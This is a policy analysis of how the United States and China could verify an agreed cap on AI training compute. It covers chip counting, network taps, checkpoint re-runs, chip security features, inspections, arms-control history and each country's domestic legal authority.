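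The traffic may contain the model and its training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. In a design by Harack and colleagues, the devices record only cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from the data without revealing it. If the operator later hands over the data for a check, inspectors can use the commitments to confirm that nobody has changed it.

Network devices don't need the most advanced chips, so the two countries could build them together in an older factory and dismantle a sample to check for hidden functions. Inspectors would also need cameras and regular cable checks to prevent the operator from sending data around the devices.

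### Re-running part of the declared work

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages. Inspectors could pick two neighboring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them, and see whether they get the same result.

If the operator divides the run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 5% of them, re-running 60 random segments would give inspectors about a 95% chance of testing at least one false segment. The re-runs would take 6% of the original computing, or about 2,400 H100-equivalents running alongside the 40,000 in the training halls.

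Even honest results may not match exactly, because chips can vary slightly in how they carry out calculations. Inspectors have to allow for this without accepting false records. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments this variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. They also warn that an operator could join records from different runs. Most segments would then pass, and a random sample would probably miss the joins.

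Inspectors would therefore need tests that take less computation and can be run on the whole record. For example, a model tends to memorize its most recent training data, so each checkpoint should show traces of the data that the operator says came just before it. Researchers have done only limited testing of these methods.

A successful re-run supports the operator's account of the declared training. It doesn't show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors still have to compare the declared work with the total chip-hours.

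The inspectors also need somewhere to re-run the computations, since China would not hand over its models and code to a data center that the United States controlled. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and operate the computers while the host controls what leaves the building. Ideally, only a short answer would leave, such as whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

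The Huawei half of the site makes this harder. Inspectors could re-run the work on Huawei chips, but they might not trust those chips. They could ask the operator to convert its code for other chips, but this would take time and make the results harder to compare. Software that imitates a Huawei chip is a poor substitute, because an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead of imitating AI chips at around 10,000 times.

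Beijing could help by requiring every developer to keep checkpoints, code and data in a standard form. But it could also order engineers to prepare false records, so standard records would offer little reassurance without the tests.

### Security features inside the chips

The chips could provide the most detailed evidence. A fecalled secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved software. The approved software could make the chip issue a signed certificate identifying the code and data it had used. The software could also keep a protected count of the certificates, so that the operator could not delete one unnoticed.

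Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without showing each other the data. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions for AI chips. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of this technology to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. In principle, inspectors could use it to learn whether China had followed the rule and almost nothing else.

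But the inspectors would have to trust a chip in the host's possession. Each chip signs its certificates with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could forge them. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. In 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. A government with thousands of chips to experiment on could try much harder. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware. Replacing the 50,000 H800s in the example would cost $1.5 billion at $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100.

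A separate security processor beside each AI chip would avoid some of these problems. Scher and Thiergart describe a sealed box that contains both and would disable the AI chip if anyone tampered with the box. The processor could monitor the chip's work or block certain kinds of work. It could be simpler than an AI chip, which would make it easier for both sides to check. Workers could also fit it to existing hardware. Beijing could order operators to install these boxes everywhere, but it would have to accept the risk that a flaw in the box might let another government switch off Chinese computers.

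### Challenge inspections

The methods so far apply to places that China has agreed to open. A challenge inspection lets inspectors who suspect a breach visit somewhere else at short notice. In the example, they might find a thick power cable running from the declared site to an undeclared building next door. A visit would show what was in the building at that moment. It might also reveal unrelated commercial or military secrets, so the host has a reason to insist on managed access.

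Inspectors would have to get into a data center quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host up to 108 hours after an inspection team reaches the country to let it inside the site. In that time an operator could delete records and perhaps remove some of the chips, although a cooling plant too large for the remaining chips would raise suspicion. No country has requested a challenge inspection under that convention. A right that governments are reluctant to use may not deter much, so a compute agreement would do well to make such visits routine.

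Beijing's power to order quick access would help inspectors only at buildings they could name. China could open all of those and still have an undeclared data center elsewhere.

### Distrust of each other's hardware

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a machine. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

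Whatever Beijing's motives, the dispute shows how hard it would be to use American chips for verification. Some proposals for compute agreements rely on the same kind of feature. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would prove their approximate location by responding to signals from servers around the world. Inspectors could use this to detect smuggling, but Beijing could see it as foreign surveillance of Chinese data centers.

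The US government would have similar doubts about Huawei's chips. A design might include a hidden function that falsified certificates, or Huawei might understate how fast its chips were. If the Ascend chips in the example were 20% faster than declared, they would provide an extra 10,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, enough for a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days.

Inspectors could catch a large understatement of chip performance by testing sample chips, unless the chips could detect the tests and slow down. For stronger evidence, inspectors would have to remove a chip's layers one by one and examine them under an electron microscope. Harack and colleagues point out that this destroys the chip, so nobody can fully check the advanced chips that a data center will go on using.

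Sampling would help if the altered chips differed physically from the rest. If 1% of the 150,000 Huawei chips were altered, dismantling 300 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of getting at least one of them. Losing 300 chips would be tolerable, though examining them would be slow and expensive. But if Huawei had put the hidden function into every chip, the chips would all look the same. Inspectors would then need to understand the design, which Huawei would be reluctant to disclose.

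American inspectors might find a site with both foreign and Chinese chips easier to work with than an all-Huawei site, because they could compare results from different makers' hardware. China's drive to replace foreign chips will leave fewer chances to do this. Beijing could order Huawei to build the same security features into all its new chips, but Washington's main worry is Beijing's control over Huawei.

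For now, putting the trusted equipment outside the AI chips makes more sense. Meters and network devices can use older, simpler parts, and both countries can watch them being made. They give less precise information than a chip could, but neither government would have to trust the other's most complicated technology.

### Combining the methods

The three main studies of these methods combine them differently. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical (features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters), and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence). If fully developed, each layer should be able to provide meaningful evidence by itself.

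Harack and colleagues rely more on technology. They consider evidence from staff useful but not dependable enough to base an agreement on. They describe two systems, one using confidential computing and the other using network devices. In both, a neutral data center would check the operator's records. Running them together would provide some protection if one failed, but a compromised neutral data center could undermine both.

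Scher and Thiergart are the most willing to give inspectors more access where verification technology is missing. For instance, if nobody has built a trusted way to check the code automatically, inspectors could read it themselves. The inspectors could live on site and have limited contact with their own government, which would reduce the risk of leaks but not remove it.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to develop. Their estimates assume strong political support.

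| Method | Estimated time until ready |
|---|---|
| Counting chips in declared data centers | Under 1 year |
| Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips | Under 1 year |
| Confirming an emergency shutdown | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of gates | Under 2 years |
| Recognizing approved work from power and network patterns | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples in a trusted data center | 1–5 years |
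| Tracking chips by their response to signals | 2–4 years |
| Secure processors beside AI chips | 2–5 years |

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on computing in data centers today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's hardware. Baker and colleagues don't set a date, but they expect the methods that depend on people to be available first.

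If an agreement had to start within a year, the secretariat could count the chips, restrict the network in the 60% of the site that serves customers, and send inspectors to read the code in the training halls. This could give useful assurance about the declared site, but China would have to give foreigners much more access than better technology would later require.

### The 2026 pilots

Engineers have begun to test some of this technology on real AI hardware. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo says it is building a system to re-run declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The system combines network taps with DiFR, which checks whether answers came from the declared model by comparing them with those a trusted copy would give using the same random choices. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove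 that an operator has wiped a computer's memory.

The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the methods, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement should produce better evidence than a demonstration that the developer controls. Amodo does not give detection rates or other results for either project, so its account does not show how well the methods work.

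Both pilots use Nvidia chips, so success would not show whether the methods work on Huawei's. Scale is another problem, especially for false alarms. If a device wrongly reported a violation on 0.1% of days, the 25,000 servers in the example would produce about 25 false alarms a day. A test on eight servers would produce about one every four months.

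## Why a state that could prove compliance may refuse to

Beijing might refuse to let foreign inspectors use the seals, meters and network devices even if they all worked and China was obeying the limit. Access that shows whether a state is complying can also show an adversary where the state is weak. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and trace many failed negotiations to it.

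Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by keeping the same balance of power and spending less. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state that intends to comply could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, if such access did the state no harm.

### Two requirements

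In their model, one state (the host) could arm itself, and another (the monitor) tries to find out whether it is doing so. The host decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to arm in secret. Arming costs money and may fail. The monitor can offer the host a better settlement in return for restraint, or respond with sanctions, its own buildup or war.

An inspected agreement must give the monitor enough access to make detection so likely that the host expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. But the monitor must not learn so much that it would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than the host can safely give, no inspected agreement is possible.

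A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose China gains 6 from a secret training run that goes undetected and loses 4 if it is caught. If p is the chance of detection, China complies when 4p is at least 6(1 − p), so p must be at least 0.6. Satellites and other outside sources provide 0.2, so inspectors have to provide the other 0.4. The agreement is worth 5 to the United States, but every extra 0.1 of detection also gives it incidental information it could use against China.

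| | Mild trade-off | Severe trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Value of incidental information for each extra 0.1 of detection | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest chance of detection that deters China from cheating | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Highest chance of detection before the United States prefers to exploit what it learns | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Is an agreement possible? | Yes, from 0.6 to 0.7 | No |

In the severe case, both countries would be better off if both kept an agreement. China would keep it if p were 0.6, but inspections would then give Washington information worth 8, which is more than the agreement is worth. An American president might sincerely promise not to use the information, but Beijing could not rely on that promise or on the next president's, so it would refuse.

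If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the full model would always allow some agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, and detection would never have to be perfect. Coe and Vaynman get similar results in an online appendix that lets both sides arm. The countries could also avoid the problem if outside sources improved enough to raise p to 0.6 without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites did this for the American–Soviet limits on long-range missiles in the 1970s.

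The model assumes that each government knows what the other stands to gain and lose. Real governments often don't, and they can misread a refusal.

### Refusing with nothing to hide

Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the staff of the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office protected him. The United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding something, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

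A Chinese refusal would be similarly weak evidence of cheating. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is cheating, and that a cheating government would refuse inspections 95% of the time and an honest one 80% of the time. A refusal should raise the official's estimate only to about 34%.

Some states refuse because they are weaker than they look. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover dangerously low stocks of some war material, and Britain could accept the risk of running low only while other countries didn't know about it. One minister called these shortages the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval treaties of the period could limit large warships without inspections because the ships took years to build and spies could count them.

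China may also have weaknesses to hide. Inspectors who checked the chip-hours at a Huawei cluster would learn how often the chips failed and how far they fell short of their advertised speed. American officials could use that information to decide which parts and tools to add to their export controls. Daley expects monitors could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. Some of these secrets are commercial, but losing them could also shift the balance of power.

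### Where AI data centers fall

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two scales to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on physical appearance, how states develop and deploy each version, and how quickly they can convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when uses are hard to distinguish, and the same access exposes more secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

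They applied the scales to 24 weapons technologies and compared the results with the history of arms control.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from about 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | Warships, aircraft and tanks. States relied on intelligence or restricted where inspectors could go. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology. States needed intrusive inspections but could tolerate them. | Drones, cyber weapons and, from about 1970, satellites. Almost no agreements. |

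Vaynman and Volpe call the lower right cell the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. The only agreement reached on a technology in that cell is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

Their forecast concerns military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code. Data centers need to be judged separately, because the study's data set excludes technologies that serve only as components of weapons, such as microprocessors, and so contains no direct test of limits on chips. A compute limit would also apply to military and civilian training alike, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for, but they would need to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work.

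The answer therefore depends on which limit is being verified. A cap on the size of data centers belongs in the upper right cell, at least for undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts. Observers can recognize such a building from outside, but its chips have many uses. A cap on training runs belongs in the dead zone, because inspectors have to look inside to learn what the chips are doing.

Technologies can move between the cells. In 1964, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the two were easy to tell apart because military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centers. Satellites moved in the opposite direction as they took on more military and commercial tasks, and the superpowers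 could no longer agree on how to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons.

A government could move AI training toward the lower left cell by confining large runs to dedicated sites with no military customers. Nuclear inspections work partly because reactors and enrichment plants usually stand apart from other military activities. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology but raised no wider security concern. Inspectors at a dedicated training site might learn a company's secrets without learning much about the army. However, the operator would no longer be free to rent idle chips to whoever wanted them.

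### Better tools and better spying

Daley argues that better instruments would make the collected data more revealing, so they may not ease the trade-off even if they let inspectors learn more from less access. A series of certificates showing that each training run stayed below the threshold could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. An analyst who combined these certificates with data on power use, satellite images, job advertisements and chip shipments might work out when the laboratory's next model was due. China would also have to consider what future AI systems could extract from records that Washington had stored.

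Daley expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, leaving the other side less certain and more likely to demand access. Better analysis might restore some certainty, but it also gives that government more reason to restrict its data.

But better analysis makes agreement harder only if it improves spying more than it improves detection. In the numerical example, an agreement is possible as long as each extra 0.1 of detection reveals information worth no more than 1.25. A tool that doubled both the detection and the incidental information from each visit would leave this ratio unchanged. Daley gives good reasons to think analysis might improve spying more, but no measurements, and the answer probably differs between methods.

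His proposed remedy, which he calls filterability, would lower the ratio. An inspection system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to state in advance what each device can reveal, then test how much information leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its results with other data.

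The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used a simple filter of this kind. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Its negotiators then devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman credit the more limited inspections with making the treaty possible.

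Inspections of training runs are harder to filter than inspections of missiles, because the network traffic that could prove compliance may contain the model itself. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it a conjecture that filtering would work on frontier computing against a hostile state. Filtering also could not stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with information from other sources.

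A neutral inspectorate could withhold what it saw and report only whether the host had complied. Both governments would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it. Beijing would have reason to doubt this, because the CIA reportedly used the inspectors in Iraq to spy.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments also have to decide how much verification is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley observes that both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

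Suppose the Soviet Union had 50 suspicious tremors a year and five were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 28% chance of including at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Seismologists could have improved both odds by narrowing the list of tremors, but they could not have determined whether a 28% chance would deter Moscow, or whether a 55% chance was worth four more visits by possible spies.

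The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so the number of inspections was not the only obstacle to a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban had a legitimate technical worry that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces the builders left. Opponents could assume the conditions that made evasion easiest and treat any remaining chance of it as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters could emphasize how hard such evasion was to carry out.

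Negotiators would have the same argument over a compute limit, since somebody can always imagine a smaller cluster or a better disguise. To make the argument more manageable, Daley wants the two countries to test verification methods jointly before their positions harden. They would agree on assumptions about how a violator would behave and publish the range of uncertainty. Scientists did similar work for the later nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

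### China's record with inspectors

As one of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, China does not have to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Since 1989 it has nevertheless offered the agency a list of civilian nuclear sites, from which the agency chooses a few to inspect. Beijing can evidently accept foreign inspectors at sensitive industrial plants, but it chooses which sites to list and leaves out its weapons plants.

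China's plutonium declarations show how easily a government can withdraw voluntary transparency. Under guidelines that nine countries adopted in 1997, China reported its civilian stock of separated plutonium to the IAEA each year. Its last report, for 2016, gave a total of about 41 kilograms. China then stopped reporting, without breaking any treaty, while it was building reactors and reprocessing plants that could produce much more plutonium. A compute agreement that depended on voluntary reports could fail in the same way, just as the information became most valuable.

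The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most encouraging example. China joined it at the start, declared former weapons production facilities, and has received several hundred inspections, many of them at ordinary chemical plants. These inspections are compulsory for every member. Chemical weapons also have only a small role in modern armies, so inspectors at a pesticide factory are unlikely to learn much about China's other forces. Vaynman and Volpe note that the main resistance to the treaty's inspections came from companies protecting trade secrets.

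The dispute over the nuclear test site at Lop Nur, in western China, shows what can happen when no one has the right to inspect. In February 2026, US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw alleged that China had carried out a secret nuclear test there on June 22, 2020. A station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor, which he said was almost certainly an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

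Independent experts were less sure. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organization that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the ratio of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from only one station. He thought the event could still have been natural. Robert Floyd, the head of the international test-ban organization, said its station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart and that the data could not establish their cause, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. China denied the allegation and accused Washington of looking for a pretext to resume its own testing.

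A site visit might have helped, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. Both countries have signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it. The case therefore doesn't show that China cheated or that it refused an inspection it had agreed to accept.

The United States has tried to learn more from outside by setting off chemical explosives underground on September 30, in an experiment meant to help it detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). American and Chinese officials have also informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories. In CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, one source said China had raised the idea first and the United States would also be open to discussing visits to test sites.

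These visits would build confidence without verifying any limit, and Beijing still rejects talks that might restrict its nuclear buildup. At their November summit in Shenzhen, the leaders of China, the United States and Russia agreed only to hold dialogues on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China maintains the United States and Russia should make large cuts in their arsenals first. Beijing could use the same argument against a cap on chips, since the United States has far more of them. The argument is weaker against the reference agreement, which requires declarations but no cuts.

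Chinese officials have said little in public about inspecting AI data centers. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for risk-based testing of AI systems and respect for national sovereignty, but does not propose international inspections. Officials don't oppose verification in principle, since China has long supported adding a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention.

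Some Chinese scientists have gone further on AI. In September 2024 Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese and Western experts issued a statement from Venice calling for international research on verification. They did not speak for the Chinese government, and supporting research is a much smaller step than admitting inspectors.

### One decision-maker, many secrets

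Central control could make it easier for Beijing to agree to inspections, because few people could block the decision. In the INF talks, the Soviet military resisted inspections, but political leaders concluded that the military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence, overruled it, and admitted the inspectors. Xi could probably overrule similar resistance.

A leader with concentrated power won't necessarily choose to prove compliance. Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, but the Soviet Union went on hiding its biological weapons program under him. A leader who can consent to verification without anyone else's approval can also withdraw that consent just as quickly.

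Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. A government that expects its rival to cheat may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. If that is right, Xi's long hold on power may make such an agreement less likely for now, and the best opportunity may come when his successor takes over.

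Central control can also make inspections riskier for the host. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse in closed states and at facilities run by the government or army, because inspectors there can discover more that the state wants to hide. State-owned carriers operate many of China's data centers, and a site that trains commercial models might also process police or military data. Outsiders don't know how many sites do both. A single national register of computing power would add to the risk, because inspectors who used it to check one site could also learn how much computing power the whole country had and where.

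Beijing could reduce the exposure by ordering its agencies to move military and police work out of the declared sites. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made a similar division, providing for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Coe and Vaynman defend this compromise, arguing that Iran might have rejected anything more intrusive and that imperfect monitoring can still be enough.

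Exempting military sites would be riskier in an AI agreement than in a nuclear one. A military base cannot make a nuclear weapon without uranium or plutonium, which were mainly produced at the monitored plants, but a military data center with enough chips can carry out an entire training run by itself. The exemption would make an agreement easier for Beijing to accept, but it would leave out the most likely place for a state-ordered breach.

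Negotiators could limit the risk of hidden runs at exempt sites by capping the number of chips there. If those sites could hold only 5,000 H100-equivalents in total, a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 19 months, but the Chinese army would probably want considerably more chips than that. To make the cap verifiable, Beijing would have to let foreigners track chips as they left Chinese factories, and would reveal roughly how much computing power its army had.

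## The same two tests applied to the United States

The reference agreement would bind the United States as well as China, so China would want to know whether the US government could make American companies declare their large training runs, and whether China could detect any they didn't declare. The US government currently has no general legal power to stop a training run or demand reports on compute. China can learn a lot about the location and size of American data centers, but very little about what they are computing.

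### What Washington can order today

For almost 15 months, the United States had a national reporting duty much like the one in the reference agreement. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at their FP16 peak. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government collect information from industry. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A later president could try to revive it, but a successor could revoke it again just as quickly.

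No federal law or regulation requires American developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The Commerce Department's center for testing AI models has an annual budget of $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the center can't license models or control their release, and tests them only with the companies' agreement. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, for classified tests of hacking ability, but this is also voluntary and happens after the model has been trained.

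Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The controls concern how models behave, for example whether they break into other systems. None of the announced commitments deals with the amount of compute.

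The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. But three of the five largest AI data centers by compute on Epoch AI's list belong to Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign. An auditor working for OpenAI might see the company's computing jobs at Oracle's site in Texas, but would have no right to see what Oracle's other customers were doing there.

Washington has much more power over compute that crosses its borders. The Commerce Department decides which foreign buyers can have advanced American chips, although its enforcement can be slow. On November 23 it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, about a year after the case went to the Justice Department, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In June the department also used export law to bar "foreign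 nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the American system "a de-facto licensing regime". But the Fable order restricted who could use a finished model, and export law would be a weak basis for stopping an American company from training one at home, unless the company depended heavily on foreign engineers.

A president could also order a company to stop before the legality of the order was settled. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so. Judges can act faster than that. An unlawful order might still disrupt a training run planned to last 29 days, but it could not sustain a limit for years.

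### State laws and bills in Congress

Some states have gone further than the federal government, though none caps the size of a training run. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it requires the largest of them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. A company has to count its training compute to know whether a law like SB 53 covers it, so some of the records that the reference agreement would need probably exist already.

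The Trump administration has tried to restrain state regulation of AI. A December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that a bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold was "unfixable", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

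Several bills in Congress would give the federal government some power to stop AI development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes three:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".
- The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
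- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place.

The first two would be poorly suited to enforcing a compute limit. A training run can exceed an agreed threshold without posing an imminent risk of catastrophe, so a company ordered to stop could challenge the order in court. Congress would need to make exceeding the threshold sufficient grounds for stopping a run.

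The November elections improved the prospects for regulation. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act is revising it to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump has also shown no interest in a binding limit, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

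If Congress did pass such a law, Washington would have the legal authority it now lacks and could probably enforce the law on companies. Only a few of them can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month, and their executives would risk prosecution for concealing one. In the earlier model, the chance of an unauthorized breach, e, would be low, as it might be in China.

### What Beijing can learn from a site in Omaha

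Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how much an outsider can establish about an American data center without the owner's help. Satellite images show that land clearing began in November 2021. A draft air permit describes the cooling towers. Epoch judged that the first two buildings had opened, based on how long each roof had been finished and whether construction around each building had stopped.

| Building | Opened or expected to open | Power for computing equipment | Compute added, H100-equivalents |
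|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

China has its own imaging satellites and could repeat this work, but it would face the same uncertainty about the chips. The first three buildings have equal power, but Epoch estimates that the third holds more than twice as much compute as the second because Google's newer chips are more efficient. If Google had filled the third building with the older mix of chips, it would hold 63,000 fewer H100-equivalents. That much compute could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 46 days. Sales records wouldn't help much, since Google designs these chips and uses most of them itself.

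More efficient chips also give the United States more room than China to hide a training run, because they fit more computing power into a site too small for satellites to find reliably. Satellite searches become unreliable below about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run Huawei chips equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. At the efficiency of Omaha's third building, the same power would support the equivalent of about 14,000 H100s. At the efficiency projected for the fifth building, it would support about 50,000, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two months.

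Other public sources make up for some of this. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch used land-use maps and gas turbine permits to study a Meta site in Ohio, and combined satellite images with Elon Musk's posts to estimate that 110,000 Nvidia chips were running at Colossus 2. In 2025, environmental lawyers published aerial thermal images of Musk's first data center in Memphis. The images showed 33 gas turbines running after the mayor had said that only 15 were on.

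Courts and Congress can reveal facts that cameras would not detect. A 2025 ruling in a copyright case disclosed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022. Lau and colleagues report that on November 19 this year, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, a Republican like the president, released administration records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. But the records ran only to May 11, and the ruling came about three years after the last downloads.

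American companies also limit what they disclose. Developers often buy land through shell companies and ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes its capital spending every quarter but doesn't break it down by data center.

### What stays hidden

Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. After nearly five years of images and a permit, outsiders still do not know which part of Google uses the chips, let alone whether it is training a model there. Users of rented sites can be even harder to identify, because contracts between AI companies and cloud providers are sometimes secret.

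Published research used to fill part of this gap. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute. DeepSeek's report on V3 the following year gave all three, so Washington could learn more about V3 from published research than Beijing could about GPT-4. If a company trains a model and never releases it, there may be no published evidence at all.

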